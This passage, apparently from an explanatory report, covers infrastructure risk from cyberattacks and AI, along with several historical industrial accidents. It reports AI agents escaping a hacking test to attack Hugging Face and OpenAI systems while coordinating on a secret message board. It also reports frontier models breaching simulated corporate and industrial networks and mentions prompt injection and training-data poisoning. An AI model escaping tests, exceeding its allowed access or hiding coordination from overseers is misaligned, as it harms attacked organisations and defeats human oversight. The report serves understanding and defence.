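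The sceptics' main argument is that to destroy a machine, an attacker has to know what the process does, which limits protect it and how the operators will react. Stuxnet, the program that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010, was built for one specific arrangement of equipment. E-ISAC and SANS considered long reconnaissance, rather than tools or technical expertise, to be the greatest strength of the attackers who cut power in Ukraine, and even so the outage lasted only hours. Many plants also have mechanical protection that no one can reprogram over a network, such as a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

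One of the most cited near misses is also doubtful. Allianz Commercial lists a 2021 incident in which a hacker supposedly raised the amount of lye in the water supply of Oldsmar, Florida, before a worker noticed and reversed the change. The FBI later said it could not confirm that anyone had broken in.

The need for plant-specific knowledge is a good reason to expect far more stoppages than explosions, but it protects some targets less than others. Each refinery is nearly unique, so what an attacker learns at one is of limited use elsewhere. But if a thousand pump houses use the same controller and program, an attacker has to study only one. In Poland, attackers could damage the same model of device at one site after another, and they had partly automated the work.

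A stoppage can also do serious harm if it lasts. A two-hour outage at a heating plant in December is an inconvenience, but a two-week outage could kill people. In the cases above, operators usually recovered quickly because they could run the equipment by hand or reload a program. Recovery was harder where attackers had ruined the electronics, as in Ukraine. If one crew can rebuild two such sites a day, it needs 15 days for 30 sites. If attackers ruined 3,000 sites and the industry had 20 crews, the repairs would take 75 days. Attacking each site would take no more skill than attackers showed in Poland, but all 3,000 would have to share a weakness.

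The record so far is fairly reassuring if the attackers did as much harm as they could, but some may have held back. The Telegraph suggested that the British attack may have been a demonstration, and a group that waits inside a network for five years is not showing what it can do. The record is also probably incomplete. The attack on the smaller Polish plant would have been recorded as a contractor's mistake if CERT Polska had not been looking for other attacks that day.

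## What changes when AI runs the controls or the attack?

Nobody has publicly attributed the 2026 attacks on American water systems or on the small British power plant to AI, as Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) points out. Basic security lapses have often been enough for attacks to succeed. AI could still change the risk, because owners are starting to put learned models into their control systems and attackers can give models much of the work that used to take a team of specialists.

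### A learned model instead of a written rule

The pump controller in the first example follows an engineer's rule to run the pump when the water level is below 80 percent. Anyone who reads the rule can work out what the pump will do at any water level, even one the tank has never reached. A learned model contains no such rule. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit past data, but this doesn't determine what the model will do when conditions are unlike the past.

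Suppose two models forecast a town's daily water demand from the temperature T, and engineers trained both on days between 10 and 30 °C:

Model A: demand = 80 + 2T

Model B: demand = 80 + 2T + 0.002 (T − 10)(T − 20)(T − 30)

Between 10 and 30 °C, the two models' forecasts always differ by less than one unit, on a demand of 100 to 140, so the training data give almost no reason to prefer either model. At −10 °C, Model A forecasts 60 units and Model B forecasts 12. If the frost has burst some pipes, the town may need more than either forecast, and a controller relying on Model B might let the tank run nearly dry.

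Conditions can also move slowly away from those in the training data. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a joint guide with agencies from six other countries, calls this drift. For example, a model may become less accurate after a plant alters its production process, even though nobody has changed the model.

Faults are harder to repair in a learned model than in conventional software. CrowdStrike's engineers could trace their crash to one missing value and add a check for it. In a learned model, the fault is usually spread over many numbers, none of which is wrong by itself. Engineers can retrain the model, but this may change its behaviour elsewhere, so they have to test everything again. Large language models usually have some randomness built in, so a fault may not recur when an engineer tries to reproduce it. Researchers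 are developing tools to explain a model's decisions, but CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether these tools are good enough for operational technology.

An attacker can mislead a simple controller by faking the reading from the level sensor, but has more ways to mislead a learned model. The attacker might find a combination of inputs that all look normal but produce a badly wrong output, or corrupt the training data so that the fault is present before anyone installs the model. An attacker can also hide instructions in a document that a language model will process, which is called prompt injection.

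Learned models can also make operators worse at handling failures. Suppose a model checks 1,000 pumps a day, one of which is about to fail, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the healthy ones. Operators then get about ten false alarms for every real one, and may well start to ignore them all. They may also lose the skill of running the plant by hand, which the Ukrainian power companies needed to restore electricity and several Minnesota towns needed to keep their water flowing.

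### When two models make the same mistake

An obvious safeguard is to have one model check another, which works best if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied whether models make the same mistakes. They tested more than 350 language models, mostly with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

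| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The chance figures assume that every wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen. Exam questions often have one especially plausible wrong answer, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than the chance rate. Eckhardt and Lee gave a similar explanation for why separate programmers fail on the same inputs. But the reason the models agree makes little difference to someone who relies on the check.

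Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Buying the second model from a different supplier is therefore a weak guarantee against shared errors, and such errors may become more common as models improve.

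How much this weakens a check depends on the task. Suppose each question has four possible answers, and the checking model is wrong on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong. The check misses an error only when both models choose the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, the check would miss about 17 percent of the errors. At the 60 percent agreement found on Helm, it misses 30 percent, which is still useful. But many control decisions have only two options, such as opening or closing a valve. Two models that are both wrong then always agree, so the check misses half of the errors.

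Kim and colleagues also used strong models instead of the official answers to grade other models. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. An engineer who has a stronger model grade a new controller's decisions could overrate the controller for the same reason.

Another experiment simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked them at random. The equivalent in a power grid would be an unusual situation that every operator's model misjudges at once. These experiments used exam questions and CVs, so their percentages can't be applied to pumps or power stations.

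### How much does AI control today?

The guide by CISA and its partners sorts uses of AI by their place in a plant, from the sensors up to the office network. Near the equipment, predictive models typically spot unusual readings, estimate when a machine will need maintenance or recommend an action to an operator. Language models are mostly used on the business side, sometimes with data exported from the plant. In the example closest to automated control, a small model inside a controller balances loads or helps keep the process in a known safe state.

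Most of these models advise a person, so a wrong output does harm only if someone acts on it or if a needed warning never appears. But the guide mixes established uses with potential ones and gives no count of either, so it can't show how many plants let a model act by itself. Driverless taxis are a clearer case of a model acting by itself, and thousands are already on public roads.

Some suppliers now sell industrial devices with AI built in, and these may need an internet connection. A utility can therefore acquire a learned model without deciding to use one, as can all the supplier's other customers. The agencies advise owners to demand details of such features and a way to switch them off. They also recommend limiting how far AI controls equipment without human involvement, and say language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. The San Francisco blackout showed that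 human approval has limits when hundreds of machines send requests for it at once.

Gartner's *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), a press release from a company that sells research and advice to businesses, predicts such a shutdown by 2028. According to IT-Online, Gartner analyst Wam Voster thinks the next great infrastructure failure may come from a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal. *Gartner warns misconfigured AI could halt G20 power* (Tarre, 2026) lists the failures Gartner expects: AI might shut down a service without human direction, misread sensor data or trigger an unsafe action.

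These failures are plausible, but the forecast is weak evidence that one will happen by 2028. The headline prediction has no probability attached, and a single shutdown in any of the G20's 19 member countries would fulfil it. If each country independently had a 5 percent chance of a shutdown, the chance of at least one would be 62 percent. It is also unclear what would count as misconfigured AI, since a misplaced decimal can stop a power grid whether or not the software contains a learned model. The forecast was announced in a press release, and readers would need the data and method behind it to judge whether 2028 is a better guess than 2035.

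Gartner proposes an override that keeps people in ultimate control. This is sensible however likely a failure is, provided the staff can still run the plant without the model.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

Far more test evidence exists about AI as an attacker than about AI running the controls. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for a model to break into. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" includes operational technology. "Zero Energy" imitates the network of a fictional commercial research company, not a power plant, and has much stronger security.

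| Published in 2026 | Range | Model | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | none |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
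| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The model's early failure on Cooling Tower is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office part of the network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A newer version of the same model completed the range a month later.

AISI also measures how long a hacking task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of almost sixfold a year. Two later models clearly beat the trend, but AISI could not tell by how much because only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more.

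The designers of earlier ranges planted a way in. Zero Energy had no planted way in, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models still found ways in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

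Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real target. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ones:

- AISI had disabled the safeguards that make public versions of the models refuse such work.
- The network had automatic protection but no security staff to respond to alarms.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
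- The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

The setup error is probably the most serious of these, because it removed part of the test. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI explaining that the models still had no login credentials but in effect began inside an already breached network. Yet many real attackers reach that position by other means, as those in Ukraine did.

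Other test conditions, if anything, lowered the results. AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human partner could each improve them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If real networks were as easy to attack, which they may not be, attempting 1,000 of them would cost about as much as one or two specialists earn in a year. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

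Criminals would also have to get around the safeguards on the leading models or use open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and modify. In 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones, and later tests by AISI found a smaller gap. The AISI tests covered progress up to February 2026, so they don't show whether open-weight models will match the jumps since then.

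### Tests on industrial equipment

The previous section's main argument against an imminent physical catastrophe was that an attacker has to understand the particular plant. Two companies have tested whether AI can supply some of that understanding.

The consulting firm Booz Allen built a laboratory network that imitates a factory, with hundreds of devices, real industrial controllers and a robotic arm. It told the AI models which network addresses to examine but gave them no engineering documents. The models achieved all eight of the firm's objectives, including moving the arm, though a person had to approve every physical action. One run went from the network's edge to its control zone in just over 16 minutes. One model identified a device as critical to safety, and another found a single gateway with access to fourteen devices, including every programmable controller that model had identified.

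According to Help Net Security, the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal functions, as a skilled engineer could have done. Their advantage was speed, since one run combined work that would have taken several specialists days. But moving a robotic arm is much easier than making a refinery destroy itself, so the experiment is only partial evidence against the sceptics' view. It does suggest that AI can shorten the long reconnaissance needed for attacks like those in Ukraine.

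The security company Frenos tested only planning, giving ten models information about industrial targets and asking them to assemble the steps of an attack. Three models succeeded in about 90 percent of attempts, while three others that Frenos also counted among the most advanced succeeded in between 17.9 and 31.9 percent (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). The strongest open-weight model succeeded in 36.2 percent.

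Frenos didn't name the models, so other researchers can't readily repeat the comparison. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* adds that some plans left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker would not have. Frenos said its tests did not show that AI could choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, so AISI's results deserve more weight.

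There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. The security firm Dragos reported that an intruder had used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to explore the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a management system at a water utility as a possible route to the controls. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached them.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

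All these models attacked targets that testers had chosen for them. The OpenAI models mentioned at the beginning escaped from a test of their hacking ability in July 2026 and attacked systems outside it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names the target outside OpenAI as Hugging Face, the company behind one of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. The models also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

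The attack involved many agents, which are running copies of a model that can act on their own. They ran on several different models, but one unreleased research model drove most of the attack. Copies of a model contain the same numbers, so any tendency that training produces is present in all of them. In this respect the incident resembles a faulty update that reaches every pump controller at once.

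The agents acted alike, but they also used a secret message board to coordinate the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so one agent's discovery could help the others. The attack probably involved both a common cause and a spreading disturbance, and it is hard to say how many agents would have joined in without the messages.

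According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the tendency had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack, and called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Alignment means that a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, analysed the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their analysis can't confirm OpenAI's account of the earlier weeks.

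OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and given them hacking tasks, so we can infer little from the incident about how often a model running a water plant would misbehave. But the incident does make it unsafe to assume that at most a few agents out of many will misbehave at the same time. If a utility used copies of one model both to run its pumps and to monitor for misbehaviour, the monitoring copies could have the same fault as the ones running the pumps.

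### Can defenders use the same models?

System owners can use the same models as attackers to find flaws. AISI had several models attack its own live systems, where they found and exploited critical, previously unknown flaws. Some were in access controls and others in third-party software. The most capable models combined several flaws to reach data they should not have been able to see. AISI has since fixed the flaws. In some cases a second model filtered the reports, but AISI's engineers then checked the findings against the code and the live system, which gave some protection against errors that the models shared.

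System owners have two advantages over attackers. They can give a model their own code and documents, and they can start looking for flaws before any attacker arrives. Correlated errors might also help them. If similar models tend to find the same flaws, an owner who searches first with a good model may remove many of the flaws that an attacker's model would find. But similar models would also miss some of the same flaws, and an attacker with a different method could still exploit those.

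But owners have to repair what they find, and an attacker may need only one flaw that they missed. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and its owner has repaired 90. If an attacker finds one of the 100 at random, there is a 10 percent chance that it is still open. If AI lets the attacker find ten, the chance that at least one is open rises to about two thirds.

Repair is especially slow in infrastructure. Many operators are short of staff and money, and Sabin notes that testing or upgrading their systems can interrupt essential services. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected network traffic, so even a defender's search for flaws could stop a pump. AISI could correct its own software, whereas a water company may have to wait for a supplier's update and then for a time when the plant can safely stop. Infrastructure defenders will therefore probably benefit later than software companies,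 although some of the most useful repairs are simple. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a local setting on one motor blocked a remote command to start it.

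## What went wrong at Chernobyl and in other industrial accidents?

Infrastructure owners are often slow to repair known flaws, and so were the Soviet organisations responsible for the Chernobyl reactors in Ukraine. On 26 April 1986 the power station's fourth reactor exploded seconds after an operator pressed the emergency stop button. The button sent rods into the reactor to stop the nuclear reaction, but in the reactor's condition that night they probably intensified it at first. Engineers had measured this effect in the same reactor when they started it up in late 1983.

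The fullest account is IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7 after the advisory group that wrote it. It corrects INSAG-1, the group's first report, published as IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). INSAG-1 relied on what Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna four months after the accident. INSAG-7 adds two later Soviet investigations, including one by a commission of the state safety regulator.

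### Steam and rods

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reactor's power rises and falls with the number of neutrons. Operators regulate that number with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Anything that pushes the number up adds what engineers call reactivity.

In Chernobyl's type of reactor, the RBMK, water flowed through almost 1,700 tubes to carry away heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. Steam absorbed far fewer, so when the water boiled, more neutrons were left to split atoms. This raised the reactor's power, which boiled more water and raised the power further.

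Such a loop becomes dangerous when each rise in power causes a larger one. As a simplified example, suppose the power rises by 1 percent, and each rise produces enough steam to cause a further rise g times as large. If g is 0.5, the rises are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2 percent, and the power settles. If g is 1.2, the rises keep growing, and only the rods can stop them. In an RBMK at full power, other effects, mainly the heating of the fuel, outweighed the effect of the steam, but below about 20 percent of full power they did not.

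The control rods also had a defect. Most of the 211 had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay under the graphite. As the rod began its 18-second descent, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the reactor. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there grew stronger until the absorbing part arrived.

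This mattered more when fewer rods were already partly inserted. With a reserve equivalent to 30 rods, an emergency stop cut reactivity strongly. With 15, the minimum in the operating rules, it had little effect in the first six seconds. With seven, it added reactivity for eight seconds. The reactor had plenty of rods, but they all shared a defect that was a common cause of failure, and inserting more of them from the top made the initial effect worse.

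The operators did not know that the emergency stop depended on this reserve. They thought the minimum was meant to help them spread the power evenly through the reactor. The computer that calculated the reserve stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure, and no automatic shutdown was linked to the reserve.

### The night of the test

The station wanted to know whether a turbine that had lost its steam could, while it slowed down, power the pumps until the diesel generators started. Earlier tests had failed because the voltage dropped too fast. The staff regarded this as an electrical test and gave little thought to the reactor. It went as follows:

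1. Early on 25 April, the operators began to reduce the power before a planned maintenance stop. At 2 p.m. the grid controller in Kyiv asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor ran at about half power until 11:10 p.m.
2. At 12:28 a.m., as an operator switched from one control system to another, the reactor's heat output fell from about 500 megawatts to 30. The plan called for at least 700, and full power was 3,200.
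3. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was accumulating in the reactor. The operators withdrew more rods to compensate, but only reached 200 megawatts. They decided to run the test at that level.
4. At 1:23:04 they shut off the turbine's steam, and four of the eight main pumps began to slow down. For about half a minute nothing on the instruments called for action.
5. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency stop button. The commission could not establish why.
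6. Three seconds later, alarms showed that the power was too high and rising too fast. At 1:23:49 another signal indicated that a tube had burst.

According to the commission, the power surged in the lower part of the reactor, where the rods were displacing water. Fuel broke apart and burst some of the tubes. The space around them could withstand only two bursts at once, and when more tubes burst, the pressure lifted the reactor's cover. This jammed the rods about halfway down and tore the remaining tubes. The water in them turned to steam, which strengthened the reaction again. Explosions destroyed the building, and large amounts of radioactive material escaped for about nine days.

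Investigators still disagreed about the trigger in 1992. INSAG-7 concludes that the control rods were probably decisive but may not have started the accident, because the slowing pumps also produced steam. The commission considered pressing the emergency shutdown button the initiating event. The institute that had designed the reactor calculated that the rods alone would not have damaged the fuel. These calculations are very sensitive to the assumed distribution of power, and a 20 percent change in it could shift the number of critically overheated fuel assemblies from 5 to 40. In Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, formerly the plant's deputy chief engineer, later disputed INSAG's account of the cooling water.

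The advisory group doubted that the exact trigger mattered, because any of several weaknesses could have destroyed the reactor. That seems right if the aim is to decide what to repair.

### Warnings that did not reach the control room

An accident in November 1975 damaged the fuel in a reactor near Leningrad of the same type as Chernobyl's. The official explanation was a badly made tube. In 1976, a government commission formed afterward recommended that the designers check whether the emergency stop was adequate, and a leading research institute wanted an additional, faster one. Neither recommendation led to a new system, and the people who ran the other reactors never learned the real causes.

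In late 1983, engineers measured the rods' reverse effect at Chernobyl's fourth reactor and at Ignalina in Lithuania. The following year, the chief designer's organisation told all plants with such reactors that it intended to limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but the limit never entered the operating rules. Apparently many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise, but they did, in almost every detail, on the night of the test.

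Lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle to fixing the reactor. Less than six weeks after the explosion, the authorities announced the main repairs, including keeping the control rods at least 1.2 metres inside the reactor and doubling the minimum control-rod reserve. Engineers later installed a system that could insert emergency rods in 2.5 seconds.

### From the operators to the design

INSAG-1 attributes the accident mainly to "wilful violations of procedure" by the operators. Six years later, the group withdrew or changed several of the charges:

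| Account in 1986 | Correction in 1992 |
| --- | --- |
| The rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| An operator's error caused the fall in power | The cause is unknown, and the control system may have malfunctioned |
| The operators ignored a printout showing too small a reserve of rods | Another power station calculated the figure, equal to 8 rods, after the accident |
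| Disconnecting the emergency cooling was a violation | The chief engineer could authorise it, and it did not affect the accident |
| An automatic shutdown that the staff had blocked would have saved the reactor | It might well have destroyed the reactor about half a minute sooner |

The last correction follows from the design of the rods. The automatic shutdown would have sent in the same rods as the button.

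The group still faulted the operators, who had let the reserve fall below the minimum and changed the test on the spot when the reactor was far from its planned condition. But the commission described how a reactor could reach nearly the same state without anyone breaking a rule. If an automatic system cut the power of a reactor with an acceptable reserve of 26 rods, xenon build-up could bring the reserve below 15 within about an hour. Any attempt to shut down the reactor could then have had the same result. This is strong evidence for putting more weight on the design, which all 15 reactors of this type in service shared, than on one crew's mistakes.

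On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, a safety specialist at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to its director that the reactor's design, not the staff, had caused the accident. In June a government council nevertheless blamed staff errors, and the Soviet delegation presented this version in Vienna. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear professionals, who had to reassure an anxious public at home, endorsed its main points. INSAG-1 did warn that some details would probably turn out to be wrong.

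INSAG-7 also blames institutions. The reactor fell short of Soviet safety standards in force when the authorities approved it, and the regulator belonged to the same state apparatus that built the plants and produced the electricity. The designers had also left many protective tasks to the operators and apparently treated them as completely reliable parts of the safety system. At low power, an operator might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour.

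### How many people died?

INSAG-1 reports 31 deaths among plant staff and emergency crews. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, gives a total of 30 in *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, made up of two workers who died on the night of the accident and 28 people who died of acute radiation syndrome within weeks. The page also cites the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, which attributes about 5,000 thyroid cancers to the accident, 15 of them fatal, and finds no evidence of any other major effect of radiation on public health.

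Estimates of eventual deaths are much higher and much less certain, because they multiply small doses by large populations. INSAG-1 projected at most 0.6 percent more cancers over 70 years among the 135,000 evacuees. For most of the remaining population of the European Soviet Union, it projected an increase of about 0.03 percent and at most 0.15 percent. If 15 million people in such a population would get cancer anyway, the increase would be between 4,500 and 22,500 cases, far too few to stand out in health statistics.

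In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three most affected governments, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. A year later, researchers led by the International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. The two figures are compatible because they cover different populations. Both depend on the assumption that even very small doses of radiation do harm in proportion to their size.

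### Three Mile Island: a light that showed a command

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted on 28 March 1979. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

The accident began when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) reported a week later that both backup supplies were out of service because someone had left their valves closed. The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel continued to give off heat. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but it stuck open when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped.

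A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the command to close. The NRC explains that no instrument showed how much water covered the fuel, so the operators judged it from the level in a connected tank, which was high. Misled by their instruments, they concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling that the automatic system had correctly started.

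A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling. That reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. Engineers at the company that had built both reactors wrote internal warnings, but the company did not pass them on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

### Bhopal: four barriers out of action

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The water reacted with the chemical and heated the tank, and about 40 tonnes of toxic gas drifted over the city. The first official count was 2,259 deaths. Later official figures exceed 5,000, and some estimates exceed 15,000.

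The plant had several defences against such a release:

- A refrigeration unit should have kept the tank cold and slowed the reaction, but managers had shut it down months earlier.
- A scrubber should have neutralised escaping gas, but it was on standby.
- A flare should have burned off the gas, but workers had removed a section of its pipe for repair.
- Water jets should have caught the remaining gas, but they could not reach the height at which it escaped.

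These defences did not fail independently. The plant was losing money and had stopped making the chemical some weeks before, so the defences may have seemed unnecessary even though the tanks were still full. One management decision or assumption can disable several safeguards that share no parts. Even in working order, the scrubber might have been too small for so much gas.

Union Carbide has long maintained that an employee deliberately put the water in, while others blame careless washing of pipes. The defences would have mattered equally in either case. Inspectors from the American parent company had warned in 1982 that the plant could have a serious release.

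### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Six patients are known to have received massive overdoses from it between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of the overdoses were fatal (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a much stronger beam at a metal target placed in front of the patient. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry. The machine was still adjusting its magnets, so part of the software missed the correction, and the machine fired the strong beam with no target in the way. This was a race condition, like the fault that emptied the AWS address record.

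*The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that an older model, the Therac-20, had the same software error. But the Therac-20 also had hardware interlocks, physical devices that limited the harm when the software was wrong. The Therac-25 relied on its computer alone, according to Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015). The Therac-20's good record was therefore evidence that its interlocks worked, not that its software was safe. Similarly, months without a crash were not evidence that CrowdStrike's program could handle the 21st field, which had not been used.

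In 1987 the manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, announced a separate circuit that would detect a dangerous pulse of radiation and stop the beam after it. This protected patients even from software errors that nobody had found. But in *The Therac-25*, written 30 years later, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor for an automatic control

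Coding errors like those in the Therac-25 are an unusual cause of accidents. Leveson and Turner found that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, where the software works as specified but the specification is wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX is a later example.

Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time, so that sensor was a single point of failure. If it gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again after the pilots corrected it.

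A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Boeing had left MCAS, the software that pushed the planes' noses down, out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. Boeing and the US regulator told airlines how pilots should respond to such a failure before the Ethiopian crash, but the crew could not recover with alarms sounding and the nose dropping.

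The Lion Air aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way the previous day. The crew on that flight cut power to the motor MCAS was using and landed safely, but their report to the mechanics left out much of what had happened. After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the model. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to push the nose down only once each time it was triggered.

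### What recurs in the five accidents

| Accident | Trigger | Hidden design weakness | Ignored precursor | State of the barriers | Role of automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chernobyl | Slowing pumps or the emergency stop | Steam and descending rods could both raise the power | Leningrad, 1975; rod measurements, 1983 | Emergency stop harmful; enclosure too weak | Operators had to do the work of automatic protection |
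| Three Mile Island | Loss of water supply, then a stuck valve | Light showed the command and not the valve's position | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Backup water supplies shut off; operators cut the emergency cooling | Responded correctly until people overrode it |
| Bhopal | Water in a chemical tank | Large store of a chemical that reacts with water | Warning by inspectors, 1982 | Off, on standby, under repair or too short | Very little |
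| Therac-25 | Quick correction at the keyboard | Software alone prevented overdoses | Overdoses from June 1985 | Hardware interlocks removed | Caused the overdoses |
| 737 MAX | False sensor reading | Automatic control used one sensor | Same fault on the previous day | Second sensor unused; pilots not informed at first | Pushed the nose down repeatedly |

In each accident, some people knew of the danger beforehand, but the operators either did not know or could not see the state of the equipment. The number of barriers also overstated the protection each time, because the barriers shared a defect, were out of service, or depended on an operator who lacked the necessary information.

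These similarities help in deciding what to inspect, but not much in estimating how likely a disaster is. Investigators search a plant's history far more thoroughly if it has exploded. If 1,000 plants each have an ignored warning in their files and one explodes, investigators will find the warning there, even though the other 999 had similar warnings and no disaster.

Automation played different roles in these accidents, so neither "more automation" nor "less automation" summarizes them well. More automatic protection would probably have helped at Chernobyl, and at Three Mile Island operators only needed to leave the automatic cooling running. In the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX, automatic control caused the harm, and the remedy was an independent check on it. None of the five cases involved a machine-learning model.

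The accidents also differ from the CrowdStrike outage in that they did not hit many systems at once. Every RBMK reactor had the faulty rods, but only one exploded. Hundreds of 737 MAX aircraft had the same version of MCAS, but two crashed, more than four months apart. A shared flaw does harm everywhere at once only if something triggers all the copies together, as CrowdStrike's file did. When the triggers are local, such as a badly planned test or a broken sensor, people can learn from the first accident before other copies fail. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide only after the second crash.

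## Are catastrophic accidents inevitable in complex systems?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984) that in some systems no amount of care will prevent every accident. He started from Three Mile Island, where small failures combined in a way that the operators could not understand at the time. That accident, like those at Chernobyl and Bhopal, looks preventable in hindsight, because some people knew of the danger and could have acted.

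### Perrow's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Every system has small failures. Parts break, people make mistakes and procedures have gaps.
2. In a system with complex interactions, some of these failures combine in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand.
3. In a tightly coupled system, the resulting disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it.

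A system with both properties will therefore sometimes have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or stopped. Perrow calls this a normal accident.

One of his examples of a complex interaction is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a submerged wreck on the Mississippi. The wreck happened to gash the hull where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed water on the fire, which spread the oil. Nobody had intended to connect the cargo to the engine room, and at first the crew could have noticed only a slight jar.

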